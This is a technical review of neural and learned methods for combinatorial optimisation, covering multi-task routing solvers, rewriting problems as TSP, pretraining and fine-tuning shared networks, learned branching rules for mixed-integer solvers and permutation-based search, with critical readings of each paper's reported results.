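URS trains for about 95 hours on one graphics card. Its 11 training problems are TSP, TSP with direction-dependent distances, orienteering, prize-collecting TSP, pickup and delivery, and six forms of vehicle routing. Its results therefore provide little evidence of what TSP training alone can do. URS has gaps of 0.45 per cent on orienteering and 1.06 per cent on prize-collecting TSP at 100 locations. DIFU-Ada, which did not train on either problem, has gaps of 8.06 and 9.61 per cent. The test instances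 and decoding differ, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much training on the target problem helps.

The figure of 99 unseen variants also overstates how new the problems are. Extra depots, a limit on route length and a rule that deliveries must precede returns add no flags. Based on the paper's list, at least 23 of the 99 variants have the same flags as a training problem. The decoder then has the same weights for both problems, and the mask is the main thing that distinguishes them. Many of the other variants recombine familiar features, such as direction-dependent distances and time windows.

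The following results are for 100 locations. The last column shows the best of three earlier multi-task solvers (MTPOMO, MVMoE and ReLD-MTL).

| Vehicle routing with | Relation to URS's training | URS gap (%) | Best earlier gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | Trained on it | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Length limit | Same flags as a training problem | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Several depots | Same flags as a training problem | 15.05 | 18.39 |
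| Several depots, time windows | Same flags as a training problem | 37.26 | 30.90 |
| Open routes, backhauls | New combination of flags | 9.35 | 5.36 |
| Open routes, backhauls, time windows | New combination of flags | 13.77 | 9.29 |
| Several depots, open routes, time windows, deliveries before returns | New combination of flags | 26.31 | 45.16 |

Whether a problem has new flags poorly predicts how difficult it is. A length limit probably changes few routes in these instances, so the trained behaviour still works. With several depots, the solver must also decide which depot serves each customer, and no training problem involved that decision.

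In the paper's main comparison on unseen problems, URS does best wherever the earlier solvers can run. In the full results, however, MVMoE does better on all eleven of the original 16 variants that were absent from URS's training, with an average gap of about 5.3 per cent compared with 7.05 per cent for URS. One likely reason is that URS's decoder receives the remaining load but not the time or the distance travelled so far. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for URS's weaker results on problems it trained on.

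The input format still seems to help URS transfer. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five yes-or-no markers, the average gap rose from 4.17 to 5.43 per cent on training problems and from 8.51 to 18.60 per cent on the same eleven unseen variants. The markers matter much more when the network has to distinguish a new problem from those it was trained on. These gaps are higher than in the main results because the tests used no flipped or rotated copies.

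Gaps for different variants are hard to compare because the reference solver changes. On orienteering with direction-dependent distances, URS finds solutions 5.47 per cent better than the reference, so the reference was far from optimal. For most problems with such distances, the reference is OR-Tools with a 20-second limit. On three ordinary problems with 1,000 customers, OR-Tools's solutions were 12 to 21 per cent worse than those of PyVRP, another classical solver. If OR-Tools is also weak on the smaller problems with direction-dependent distances, URS's reported gaps there, often between 6 and 15 per cent, are too low.

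### Rewriting a problem as a TSP

A third option is to keep the solver's task fixed and rewrite other problems to fit it. *UniCO* (Pan, Xiong et al., 2025) rewrites several problems as "general TSP", which allows any table of distances between cities. The distances need not match positions on a map, and a direct trip may be longer than a detour.

The Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour can visit every node of a network once using only existing links, is simple to rewrite as a TSP. Each node becomes a city. Linked cities are given a distance of 0 and unlinked cities a distance of 1, so a tour of length 0 exists exactly when the network has such a cycle. The number of cities equals the number of nodes, but the TSP lacks almost all the geometry that helps an ordinary solver, because the cities have no coordinates and most choices are ties.

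Logic problems also grow when they are converted to a TSP. In 3SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, with at most three variables per clause. Pan and colleagues turn each variable into a chain of cities. Travelling along the chain in one direction means "true" and in the other "false". Each clause becomes one more city, which the tour can reach by a detour from the chain of any variable whose value makes the clause true. A tour with a total distance of zero visits all the clause cities and so gives a valid assignment.

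A formula with V variables and C clauses converts to a problem with 2VC + C cities. Three variables and two clauses need 14 cities, while 100 variables and 400 clauses need 80,400, with about 6.5 billion entries in the cost table. The main experiments went up to about 100 cities, which is enough for, say, five variables and nine clauses. Such a formula has only 32 possible assignments, which a simple program could check almost instantly.

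The solver must also accept a cost table as input. Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2021) designed MatNet for this purpose in *Matrix Encoding Networks for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*. It encodes the relations between items directly, so it needs no coordinates. Pan and colleagues used MatNet as a baseline and trained one version only on asymmetric TSP, with random costs that can differ by direction. This version tests whether rewriting other problems is enough for a TSP-trained network to solve them.

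The TSP-trained network mostly failed on other problems, even when they were written as TSP instances. At about 50 cities, it solved 11.8 per cent of the Hamiltonian cycle instances and none of the 3SAT instances. At about 100, it solved none of either, although every instance had a solution. It even failed on ordinary maps with 100 cities, where its tours averaged 19.1 in length, compared with 9.7 for the nearest-neighbour heuristic and an optimum of 7.8. The distance tables for all these inputs look very different from the ones in training.

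Training on all the problem types works much better. MatPOENet, a modified MatNet, was trained on a mixture of asymmetric TSP, map-based TSP, Hamiltonian cycle and 3SAT. It receives a rough nearest-neighbour tour as a starting hint. With eight runs per instance at about 100 cities, it solved 99.5 per cent of the Hamiltonian cycle instances and 77.1 per cent of the 3SAT instances. In its longer setting, LKH solved 100 per cent of the Hamiltonian cycle instances and 44.8 per cent of the 3SAT instances.

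The 3SAT result is impressive as a test of general TSP solvers, but the comparison leaves out dedicated logic solvers, which work on the original formula and avoid the extra cities. Mixed training also reduces solution quality. MatPOENet's gap is about 5 per cent on 100-city maps and 19 per cent on asymmetric TSP, compared with less than 4 per cent for the version of MatNet trained only on asymmetric TSP.

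### How far each method reaches beyond routing

DIFU-Ada depends on the new solution resembling a TSP tour, and even some routing problems may have solutions that don't. In the two-round delivery plan from the five-city example, depot A has four links, whereas every city in a TSP tour has two. A formula could reward the extra links, but the network's own predictions would work against them. Lei and colleagues did not test vehicle routing.

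They outline a method for time windows but give no results for it. Each city becomes a set of copies, one for every possible arrival time, and the formula requires the tour to visit exactly one copy of each city. A three-hour window in one-minute steps would need about 180 copies per city. They name the restriction to routing as a key limitation of their experiments. Someone could still write a cost formula for a factory schedule, but jobs and machines have no map coordinates, which the TSP network needs as input.

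URS can drop features that a problem does not use by setting their inputs to zero. Adding features is harder because they need new, untrained inputs, such as those for machines and processing times in a scheduling problem.

Rewriting problems as TSP instances has the widest reach in theory, because it works for a very large class of problems. Pan and colleagues list maximum independent set, flow-shop scheduling and several others as candidates. But a rewriting that preserves optimal solutions may not preserve good ones. On a map, a tour 1 per cent longer than the optimum is nearly as useful. In a rewritten Hamiltonian cycle problem, a tour with even one link of cost 1 is not a valid answer, and a nearly perfect 3SAT tour may not give a usable assignment at all. This is a serious drawback for heuristics, whose strength is finding good but imperfect solutions.

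Newer work uses rewriting to train a network, without requiring it to solve the rewritten problem. *ConRep4CO* pairs each training instance with its version as a logic formula and trains the network to produce similar internal representations for both. On maximum independent set and three other graph problems, this reduced the gaps of problem-specific baselines by 32 to 61 per cent. *Can Computational Reducibility Lead to Transferable Models for Graph Combinatorial Optimization?* uses known rewritings between graph problems to guide pretraining before fine-tuning on a new problem. Both approaches apply to problems other than routing, but neither uses a network trained only on TSP.

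## Does training on some problems make a network quicker to adapt to others?

A network that already solves some optimisation problems usually needs less training to learn another one. Studies from 2024 to 2026 consistently show this for routing, scheduling and graph problems. But most of the new problems in these studies closely resemble one the network had trained on, and there is little evidence that training on unrelated problems helps.

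The main obstacle in zero-shot routing is that the network has never learned to use some of the new problem's inputs, such as prizes or order sizes. Fine-tuning lets it learn to use them. Fine-tuning also makes good results easier to get, so the useful comparison is with the same network trained from scratch on the new problem.

### Starting from a TSP network

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Problem Learning for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems*, trained Kool and colleagues' attention network on TSP and then fine-tuned it on orienteering and prize-collecting TSP. For orienteering, they added three small layers to supply the depot's position, the prizes and the remaining tour length. Fine-tuning started with random weights in these layers and the TSP weights in the rest of the network.

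They fine-tuned in two ways. Full fine-tuning trains all 694,000 weights. The other method freezes the TSP weights and trains only about 198,000, which belong to the new layers and to adapters, small networks inserted into the encoder. The gaps below are for the best of 1,280 sampled solutions per instance.

| Problem | Customers | From scratch (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Adapters only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
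| Orienteering | 20 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Orienteering | 50 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Orienteering | 100 | 1.62 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Prize-collecting TSP | 20 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Prize-collecting TSP | 50 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Prize-collecting TSP | 100 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

TSP pretraining halves the gap on orienteering at 100 customers. The adapter results are more direct evidence of transfer, because the network's frozen weights were trained only on TSP, yet it beats a network trained entirely on the target problem.

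Lin and colleagues trained each network on the target for 100 epochs (rounds of training), or 64 million instances at the largest size. The fine-tuned networks had already been trained on TSP. Lin and colleagues chose 100 epochs so that the training curves would level off, which makes it less likely that the network trained from scratch needed more training.

Giving every customer the same prize makes the orienteering test easier. The network only has to visit as many customers as it can, without weighing large prizes against long detours, which TSP training cannot teach. Prizes and penalties vary in the prize-collecting test, where the improvement at 100 customers is smaller.

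The benefit also depends on the network. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with POMO on capacitated vehicle routing. They measured each gap relative to the best network in the comparison. Pretraining reduced the gap from 1.52 to 0.98 per cent at 50 customers, but only from 1.08 to 1.06 per cent at 100. On nine benchmark instances with about 100 to 500 locations, the network trained from scratch performed best on five and the fully fine-tuned one on four.

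### GOAL's shared backbone

A TSP backbone still expects coordinates, which a factory schedule does not have. Drakulic, Michel and Andreoli (2024), in *GOAL*, designed a network that needs none. They trained it on eight problems:

- asymmetric TSP, with direction-dependent distances
- capacitated vehicle routing, with and without time windows
- orienteering
- job-shop scheduling
- unrelated-machine scheduling, where each job takes a different time on each machine
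- knapsack
- minimum vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network

Classical solvers produced good solutions to a million random instances of each problem, and GOAL learned to imitate them one step at a time.

GOAL represents every instance as a set of nodes, with numbers attached to single nodes and to pairs of nodes. In vehicle routing, a customer's order size belongs to a node and the distance between two customers belongs to a pair. In job-shop scheduling, an operation's processing time belongs to a node, and a pair records whether one operation must precede another. These numbers pass through four stages:

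1. An input adapter, specific to the problem, converts the numbers for each node into 8 values and the numbers for each pair into 4.
2. A codebook, which is a table of weights shared by all problems, expands each of these short lists to 128 values.
3. The backbone, also shared, processes them in nine attention layers.
4. An output adapter, again specific to the problem, gives each node a score for being chosen next.

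GOAL's backbone has 2.1 million weights, and the adapters for each problem have a few thousand. After each choice, GOAL treats the rest of the problem as a new, smaller instance, as BQ does.

The codebook is meant to make the problems share the backbone. If each input adapter produced all 128 values directly, each problem could use its own part of them, and the backbone would behave like eight separate networks. Passing every problem through the same 8 values makes this harder. Removing the codebook had no significant effect on the training problems, but it made fine-tuning on new problems less stable and left larger gaps, so tests on the training problems alone would not have shown its benefit.

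To the usual key vector k of one node and query vector q of another, GOAL's attention adds vectors computed from the pair:

score(m, n) = (kₘ + k′ₘₙ) · (qₙ + q′ₘₙ).

In asymmetric TSP, the cities have no coordinates, so the network gets distance information through k′ and q′. Scheduling problems also have different types of node, such as operations and machines. GOAL runs separate attention steps for each combination of types but uses the same weights in all of them. In a small training run on job-shop scheduling, this gave a gap of 4.6 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent when the network treated all nodes alike.

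Drakulic and colleagues state that pure zero-shot transfer is impossible with this design, because every problem has its own features and needs its own adapters, which must be trained on at least a few instances. Before that training, a new adapter has random weights, so the backbone receives processing times or prizes as an arbitrary mixture of values. They compare this to multilingual language models, which must encounter a language's vocabulary at least once. The limit is specific to designs that need new adapters for each problem. URS avoids it with a fixed list of inputs, but can only take problems that those inputs describe.

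### The cost of generality

Drakulic and colleagues also trained the same architecture separately on each problem. The gaps below are for greedy decoding on 128 test instances per problem.

| Problem | Trained on this problem only (%) | Trained on all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric TSP | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Vehicle routing | 2.34 | 3.16 |
| Vehicle routing with time windows | 2.61 | 3.82 |
| Orienteering | −0.04 | 0.43 |
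| Knapsack | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated-machine scheduling | 2.82 | 3.84 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 2.73 | 4.13 |

(The negative gap means that the network did slightly better than the reference solver.)

The shared network does worse on every problem, by 0.02 to 1.4 percentage points, but this is a modest loss given that it replaces eight networks. Some of the loss may come from limited capacity, since the eight separate backbones have about 17 million weights in total and the shared one has 2.1 million.

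The shared network does worse against the best available specialist. On vehicle routing, POMO has a gap of 1.21 per cent in the same comparison, so the shared network is about 2 points behind it rather than 0.8.

### Fine-tuning on eight new problems

Drakulic and colleagues then fine-tuned GOAL on eight problems that were not in its training set. Judging by the problems' definitions, at least seven are closely related to a training problem.

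| New problem | What it asks for | Closest training problem |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling repairman | Visit all customers with the least total waiting time | Asymmetric TSP |
| Sequential ordering | Asymmetric TSP in which some cities must come before others | Asymmetric TSP |
| Prize-collecting TSP | Balance tour length against penalties for skipped cities | Orienteering |
| Open vehicle routing | Vehicle routing without the return to the depot | Vehicle routing |
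| Split-delivery routing | Vehicle routing where several vehicles may share one order | Vehicle routing |
| Open-shop scheduling | Job-shop scheduling with the operations of a job in any order | Job-shop scheduling |
| Maximum independent set | The largest set of nodes with no links between them | Minimum vertex cover |
| Maximum coverage location | Place a few facilities so that they cover the most demand | None obvious |

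Independent set and vertex cover are almost the same problem, because removing a smallest vertex cover from any network leaves a largest independent set. In the chain A–B–C, for example, B alone touches both links, and the remaining nodes, A and C, form the largest independent set. Drakulic and colleagues used the same classical solver for both problems.

For each new problem, fine-tuning starts with random adapters and lets all the backbone's weights change. In the main experiment, the network had no solved examples. It sampled 128 solutions to each instance and learned to imitate the best one if it was sufficiently better than the network's current solution. Fine-tuning took a few hours on average. On all eight problems, the fine-tuned network beat one trained from scratch in the same way for a comparable time.

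That result concerns speed and doesn't show whether the network trained from scratch would eventually catch up. The time limit also doesn't count GOAL's week of pretraining. Fine-tuning on 128 solved instances is even faster, taking only minutes, but training from scratch is a weak baseline there because 128 instances are very few for a network with 2.1 million weights.

The published curves show the best of ten runs, both for fine-tuning and for training from scratch. This treats the two methods equally but doesn't show how reliable each one is. If someone who trains once has a 20 per cent chance of a good result, the best of ten runs will still look good about 89 per cent of the time.

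GOAL could also beat a network trained from scratch even if training on eight problems were no better than training on one. For example, it may learn open vehicle routing quickly just because it was already trained on ordinary vehicle routing. Drakulic and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the single-task network for the most closely related problem, which for open vehicle routing is the vehicle-routing network. This network has the same architecture as GOAL and was trained on the related problem, so if GOAL still adapts better, the other seven problems should be the reason. The single-task network even starts with an advantage, since it is better at the related problem.

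In this test, which used solved examples, the shared network did as well or better on all four problems. Drakulic and colleagues take this as a hint that the training problems reinforce one another. Even a tie would be useful in practice, because nobody would have to work out which earlier problem is the closest match. But the test doesn't show which of the other problems helped. Open vehicle routing, for example, may have benefited from time windows and orienteering but not from knapsack or scheduling. Training a network on everything except routing and then fine-tuning it on a routing problem would be a better test of transfer between domains.

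### Newer ways to pretrain

*Aligning LLMs with Graph Neural Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignOPT, which combines an encoder based on GOAL's with a language model. The language model turns written descriptions of the problem and of each node into vectors. Pretraining then adjusts the encoder so that its vector for each node matches the vector for that node's description. After pretraining, AlignOPT no longer needs the language model, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and a decoder to solve problems.

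Feng and colleagues call vehicle routing with backhauls and maximum independent set "unseen", but their pretraining data included both, and they give no fine-tuning results for either. They report fine-tuning on split-delivery routing, prize-collecting TSP and a version of the latter with uncertain prizes, all with 50 locations. AlignOPT converged within 40 to 80 epochs, while the comparison network trained from random weights for 200. However, AlignOPT had already been fine-tuned to solve a single problem before this test. The faster learning could come from ordinary solver training, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, rather than from the language model.

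AlignOPT did much worse on its training problems without the language model. On TSP with 100 cities, the gap rose from 0.38 to 7.86 per cent. But the written descriptions also contain useful calculations, such as each city's three nearest neighbours, so the benefit may not have come from the language model's own knowledge.

Both GOAL and AlignOPT learn from many different problems. Drakulic and colleagues argue that optimisation has no general pretraining task like those for text and images, because graphs contain little redundancy. Maps do have some regularities, since rotating or reflecting a map leaves its best tour unchanged. Aguado, Fuertes and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Pretraining for Graph Combinatorial Optimization*, used this property for pretraining and improved tour length by 6.57 per cent on 1,000-city TSP. They report results only for TSP, and a knapsack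 instance has no map to rotate or reflect. *Graph Optimization Foundation Model* (2025) instead pretrains on the connections and distances of one fixed network, such as a road network, and then handles several problems on it. The model reuses its knowledge of that network, which would be of little use for the same problem in another city.

The most systematic tests on held-out problems have used graph problems. *Can Computational Reducibility Lead to Transferable Models for Graph Combinatorial Optimization?* covers six, including independent set, vertex cover and maximum clique (the largest set of nodes all linked to one another). Pretraining on five almost always made the network converge faster on the sixth, and it avoided negative transfer, where earlier training makes the result worse. But holding out one problem is a weak test of whether the network can adapt to new problems, because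 when independent set is held out, the network still trains on vertex cover, which is closely related.

*UniHetCO* (Nguyen and Safro, 2026) removed the need for new adapters by making the objective and constraints part of the input. For each link between nodes u and v, independent set requires xᵤ + xᵥ ≤ 1 and vertex cover requires xᵤ + xᵥ ≥ 1, where x is 1 for a chosen node and 0 otherwise. The network receives these constraints as extra nodes and weighted links, so it can run on a new problem of this kind without fine-tuning.

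The problems share an input format, but their objectives differ in scale, and in preliminary experiments the problems with larger values dominated the changes to the shared weights. Nguyen and Safro therefore rescale each problem's contribution so that none outweighs the others. They report results on four graph problems that are competitive with other networks that learn without solved examples, and strong potential for adapting from one problem to another.

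## Do learned rules inside exact solvers work on new kinds of problem?

Learned rules can speed up an exact solver on problem classes not used in training, but they seem to need very varied training data. A rule trained on eight classes slowed the open-source solver SCIP on new classes, while one trained on several hundred made it about 15 per cent faster, counting only the instances that SCIP solved in time with that rule. On public collections of unrelated problems, SCIP's hand-written default rule still does better than the learned ones.

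GOAL needs new adapters for each problem because every problem reaches it in a different form. Exact solvers mostly avoid this difficulty, since they take all problems in one format, the mixed-integer linear program:

minimise c · x subject to Ax ≤ b, where some of the variables in x must be whole numbers.

TSP and job-shop scheduling both fit this format. In TSP, each possible link has a variable that is 1 if the tour uses the link and 0 otherwise. In job-shop scheduling, a variable can record which of two jobs a machine does first. A rule whose inputs come from c, A and b, or from the progress of the search, can therefore run unchanged on a new problem, which makes zero-shot transfer well defined.

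### Branch and bound with two variables

Suppose a workshop builds x tables at a profit of 70 each and y cabinets at a profit of 60 each. Every piece takes one day, and the workshop has six days. A table uses nine planks and a cabinet five, and there are 45 planks:

maximise 70x + 60y subject to x + y ≤ 6 and 9x + 5y ≤ 45, where x and y are whole numbers of at least 0.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The resulting problem, called the relaxation, is easy to solve and gives x = 3.75, y = 2.25 and a profit of 397.5. No whole-number plan can earn more than that. The solver then branches, splitting the problem in two on a variable with a fractional value. If it picks x, the two halves are:

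- x ≤ 3: the relaxation gives x = 3 and y = 3, a valid plan with a profit of 390.
- x ≥ 4: the relaxation gives x = 4 and y = 1.8, with a profit of 388. Nothing in this half can beat 390, so the solver discards it.

The solver has now proved that 390 is optimal after three subproblems, or nodes. If it picks y instead, the half with y ≥ 3 leads to the same plan, but the half with y ≤ 2 has a bound of 392.2 and might contain a better plan. The solver has to split that half on x before discarding it, for a total of five nodes. On large problems, poor choices like this can multiply the size of the search.

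Strong branching chooses a variable by trying every candidate. For each one, it solves the relaxations of both halves and multiplies the two changes in the bound. The score is 7.5 × 9.5 ≈ 71 for x and 5.3 × 7.5 ≈ 40 for y, so it picks x. But comparing the two variables took four relaxations, and the better choice saved only two nodes. With 100 fractional variables, it would solve 200 relaxations at every node.

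SCIP's default rule uses strong branching mainly early in the search. Once it has branched on a variable often enough, it uses the average change in the bound from those earlier branchings instead. A learned rule replaces this default rule in choosing which variable to branch on.

### A network that imitates strong branching

Gasse, Chételat and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict which variable strong branching would choose. Its input is a graph with one point for each variable, one for each constraint, and a link wherever a variable appears in a constraint. The workshop problem has four points and four links. The network passes information from variables to constraints and back, then gives each candidate variable a probability. Like the routing networks, it accepts problems of any size.

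Gasse and colleagues recorded 100,000 strong-branching decisions for each of four problem families and trained a separate network on each. One family was set covering, which means choosing sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. The set-covering network was trained on instances with 500 constraints. On instances with 2,000, it solved 70 of 100 runs within an hour, against 65 for SCIP's default rule, and was about 11 per cent faster on average. But on maximum independent set instances only twice the training size, the network solved 82 of 100 runs, while the default rule solved all of them.

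This tests whether the rules work on different sizes of problem within one family, and most later work has done the same. *A Distance Metric for Mixed Integer Programming Instances* (2025) notes that researchers usually test learned methods on larger instances rather than structurally different ones, and that the resulting models often fail on mixed collections. *Dynamic Stratified Contrastive Learning with Upstream Augmentation for MILP Branching* (2025) reports that its method cuts solving time by an average of 12.36 per cent, but leaves generalisation across problem types to future work.

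### Why fewer nodes can take longer

On the smallest set-covering instances, strong branching needed 17 nodes and 17.3 seconds, SCIP's default rule needed 54 nodes and 9.0 seconds, and the network needed 134 nodes and 6.6 seconds. The network was the fastest despite needing the most nodes because it spent the least time on each node, including the time to choose a variable.

Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, compared a network of this kind with a much smaller model, a formula with about 1,600 coefficients instead of 64,000 weights. These are their averages for medium-sized set-covering instances, with the time per node calculated from the other two columns:

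| Branching rule | Nodes | Seconds | Milliseconds per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP default | 2,381 | 60 | 25 |
| Graph network on an ordinary processor | 1,932 | 125 | 65 |
| Graph network on a graphics card | 1,932 | 48 | 25 |
| Small formula | 2,337 | 40 | 17 |

On an ordinary processor, the network gives the smallest search but the longest solving time. Running the network on a graphics card cuts that time by more than half without changing any decisions. The formula agrees with strong branching less often than the network does (58 per cent against 62), but it takes so little computation that the solver finishes first.

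Node counts also make SCIP's default rule look more efficient than it is. While testing a variable, SCIP may find that one of the two resulting subproblems has no solution and tighten the problem accordingly. This shrinks the later search, but the node count leaves out the work of testing. Bayramoğlu and colleagues therefore avoid comparing SCIP's node counts with those of the learned rules.

They fitted and tested each formula on a single family, so their results are not evidence of transfer. However, four terms appeared in all 20 formulas (five for each of four families), which is a hint of something general. One of these terms is the product of a variable's distances to the whole numbers just below and above it, which is largest when the variable is halfway between them.

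### Describing the search instead of the problem

A rule that learns from constraints may pick up patterns specific to set covering. In *Parameterizing Branch-and-Bound Search Trees to Learn Branching Policies*, Zarpellon, Jo and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by giving their network a description of the search instead, which differs less from one problem to the next. The network receives 25 numbers about each candidate variable, such as its current value and the results of earlier splits on it. Another 61 describe the search as a whole, including its depth, its growth and how the bounds have moved.

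In the full version, called TreeGate, the second set of numbers controls how much weight the network gives to each feature of the candidates. This lets the network adjust during a search, since the best choice early on may be a poor one later. Zarpellon and colleagues trained it to imitate SCIP's default rule on 19 problems from public libraries, then tested it on eight others.

| Branching rule | Average nodes on the eight test problems |
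|---|---|
| SCIP default | 713 |
| SCIP default, counting the hidden work | 1,277 |
| TreeGate | 2,239 |
| Same network without the search description | 3,069 |
| Past bound changes only | 4,674 |
| Gasse and colleagues' network | 33,714 |
| Random choice | 61,828 |

The last three of these rules reached the one-hour limit on some problems, so their averages are rough. The graph network was also trained on the same 19 problems, which are probably far less varied than the data it needs. It also had to imitate strong branching, which takes more computation. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against describing a problem by its constraints.

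Zarpellon and colleagues picked the final networks whose searches used the fewest nodes over all 27 problems, including the eight test problems, which should have played no part in the choice. This probably did not decide the outcome of the main comparison, because all four TreeGate versions that they list averaged between 2,239 and 2,849 nodes on the test problems, while all five versions without the search description averaged more than 3,000.

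A more serious limitation is that they report only node counts. They also turned off the solver's own heuristics for finding good solutions and gave it the optimal value in advance. This is a standard way to isolate the effect of branching, but someone solving a new problem does not know its optimal value.

Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025), in *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization*, used the same features and a similar solver set-up. Their rule, TGPPO, learns by trial and error on 25 problems, with rewards that depend on how its search compares with that of SCIP's default rule. They tested it on 66 other problems. At least one of these, pp08a, is not very new, because it appears to be the training problem pp08aCUTS without some added constraints.

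TGPPO needed fewer nodes than T-BranT, an earlier learned rule, on 79 per cent of the 33 easier test problems. Its average was still higher, at 1,589 nodes against 1,318, because it did much worse on a few problems. On one, T-BranT needed a single node and TGPPO needed 1,315. On another, T-BranT needed about 7,300 and TGPPO about 54,000.

SCIP's default rule averaged 731 nodes and beat TGPPO on about four in five of these problems. That average leaves out the hidden work, which nearly doubled the default rule's count in the earlier test. A correction of that size would put the default rule level with T-BranT. Only a comparison of solving times could show which rule is better, and Ben Mhamed and colleagues leave that to future work.

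### Training on hundreds of problem classes

The public libraries contain too few suitable problems for large-scale training, so Li, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) used a language model to create new ones in *Towards Foundation Models for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*. Their system, MILP-Evolve, starts from eight familiar problem classes, including set covering, knapsack and facility location, each written as a short program that generates instances. The language model changes a program by adding or deleting constraints, combining it with another class or moving it to a new application. For example, it might add a rule to an auction problem that certain bids exclude each other, and then add a choice of sites where the bids take place.

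Many of the generated programs were faulty, impossible to solve or trivial. The system adjusted their parameters and kept those that took SCIP 20 to 180 seconds and met several size limits. It obtained 2,006 usable classes from 9,044 requests to the language model.

For the branching experiment, Li and colleagues split 800 classes into 579 for training, 59 for validation and 162 for the final test. They trained a network much like that of Gasse and colleagues to imitate strong branching, then ran it on the test classes with no further training. The table compares this network with the same network trained on less varied data.

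| Training data | Change in speed against SCIP's default (%) | Same, ignoring the network's own running time (%) | Solved within 200 seconds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original classes | −30.7 | −16.6 | 49.6 |
| Eight classes, many more parameter settings | −3.7 | +5.9 | 64.5 |
| Eight classes, plus variations from a generative model | −26.2 | −13.5 | 49.1 |
| MILP-Evolve classes | +15.5 | +21.0 | 70.9 |

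This is the best evidence so far that a branching rule can transfer without retraining. The network's design barely differs from the 2019 one, so the improvement comes mainly from the data. In the second row, training on more settings of the same eight classes, such as different sizes and densities, removed most of the slowdown, so part of the original failure came from the narrow range of training instances and not from unfamiliar constraints. Adding new classes improved the results further. The larger data sets also contained more instances, but when Li and colleagues held the total number fixed in separate tests, the network's agreement with strong branching still rose with the number of classes.

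The 15.5 per cent figure can overstate the learned rule's advantage, because it covers only instances that the rule solved within 200 seconds. For example, the default rule might take 100 seconds on each of ten instances, while the learned rule takes 85 seconds on seven and reaches the limit on three. The learned rule would then score as 15 per cent faster, although it took 1,195 seconds in total against 1,000 and left three instances unsolved. The results table doesn't show what share of instances the default rule solved, so it is unclear how much this affected the figure. The rows also average over different sets of instances, so the differences between them are approximate.

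Li and colleagues also switched off presolving, which simplifies a problem before the search, and cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation. Both are standard parts of SCIP, and with them on, a better branching rule may help less. Even in this simplified solver, the learned rule was slower than the default on some test classes.

The test classes are new, but they were derived from the same eight original classes as the training classes, and some may closely resemble them. A stricter experiment used 50 classes generated from six other problems, including job-shop scheduling, bin packing and graph colouring, but Li and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 40 per cent of these classes before testing it on the rest. The broadly pretrained network matched strong branching's choice 30.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a network trained from scratch (28.9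 per cent). A network pretrained on only the eight original classes did worse than both, at 23.1 per cent. They give no solving times for this test.

They did not test branching on MIPLIB, the main public library, because only 13 of its instances took between 20 and 300 seconds to solve. So none of the experiments here combines varied training with tests on unrelated public problems that measure a complete solver's solving time.

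### One problem, many formulations

Similar problems can give a network different inputs even when they share a format. In the workshop example, the two constraints sum to 10x + 6y ≤ 51. Including this as an extra constraint rules out no additional plans, but it changes the input graph. Replacing x with 5 − x′ changes the coefficients but still describes the same plans.

*Reformulation-Contrastive Learning for Mixed Integer Programs* (Bouaneni, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs for pretraining. The network learns to keep its description of a variable the same when a redundant constraint is added, and to change it predictably when a new variable is substituted. This pretraining requires no solved examples. On unseen problem classes, the descriptions still had these properties, and they were a useful starting point for predicting which yes-or-no variables equal 1 at the optimum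 and which constraints hold with equality. These are prediction tasks, and it is not yet known whether the same pretraining would help a solver branch.

Solvers for SAT, the general form of 3SAT, also have to choose variables. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network to suggest an order before the search begins. The suggested order sped up the solver on random formulas and on artificial ones that resemble industrial problems, including some much larger than those in training. It gave no speedup on harder industrial formulas, partly because the solver's own rules soon overwrote it. These results are stronger evidence about the effects of size and difficulty than about transfer between families of formulas, which still has little evidence either way.

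## Can a search procedure learned on TSP be reused for scheduling and assignment?

A search procedure developed on TSP can run on factory scheduling without retraining. On large instances it beat a simple search that started from scratch, but its schedules were much worse than those that ordinary scheduling rules produce. It lost to the same kind of simple search on quadratic assignment and linear ordering. Its operators and the rules for combining them carried over, but the preferences learned on TSP made no measurable difference on other problems.

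In March 2026, Chacón Sartori and colleagues presented GEAKG (Generative Executable Algorithm Knowledge Graph), the search procedure learned on TSP. Branching rules can move between problems because exact solvers take every problem as a mixed-integer program. GEAKG instead uses permutations, or orderings of n items, as the shared format.

### One ordering, four problems

The ordering (2, 4, 1, 3) is a solution to four different problems:

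- TSP: visit city 2, then 4, 1 and 3, and return to 2.
- Job-shop scheduling: when several jobs need the same machine, job 2 has the highest priority, then 4, 1 and 3.
- Quadratic assignment: put facility 1 in location 2, facility 2 in location 4, facility 3 in location 1 and facility 4 in location 3.
- Linear ordering: rank item 2 first, then 4, 1 and 3.

An operator that swaps two entries or reverses a stretch of the list can therefore run on all four. Job-shop scheduling needs an extra repair step, because each job's operations must stay in a fixed order.

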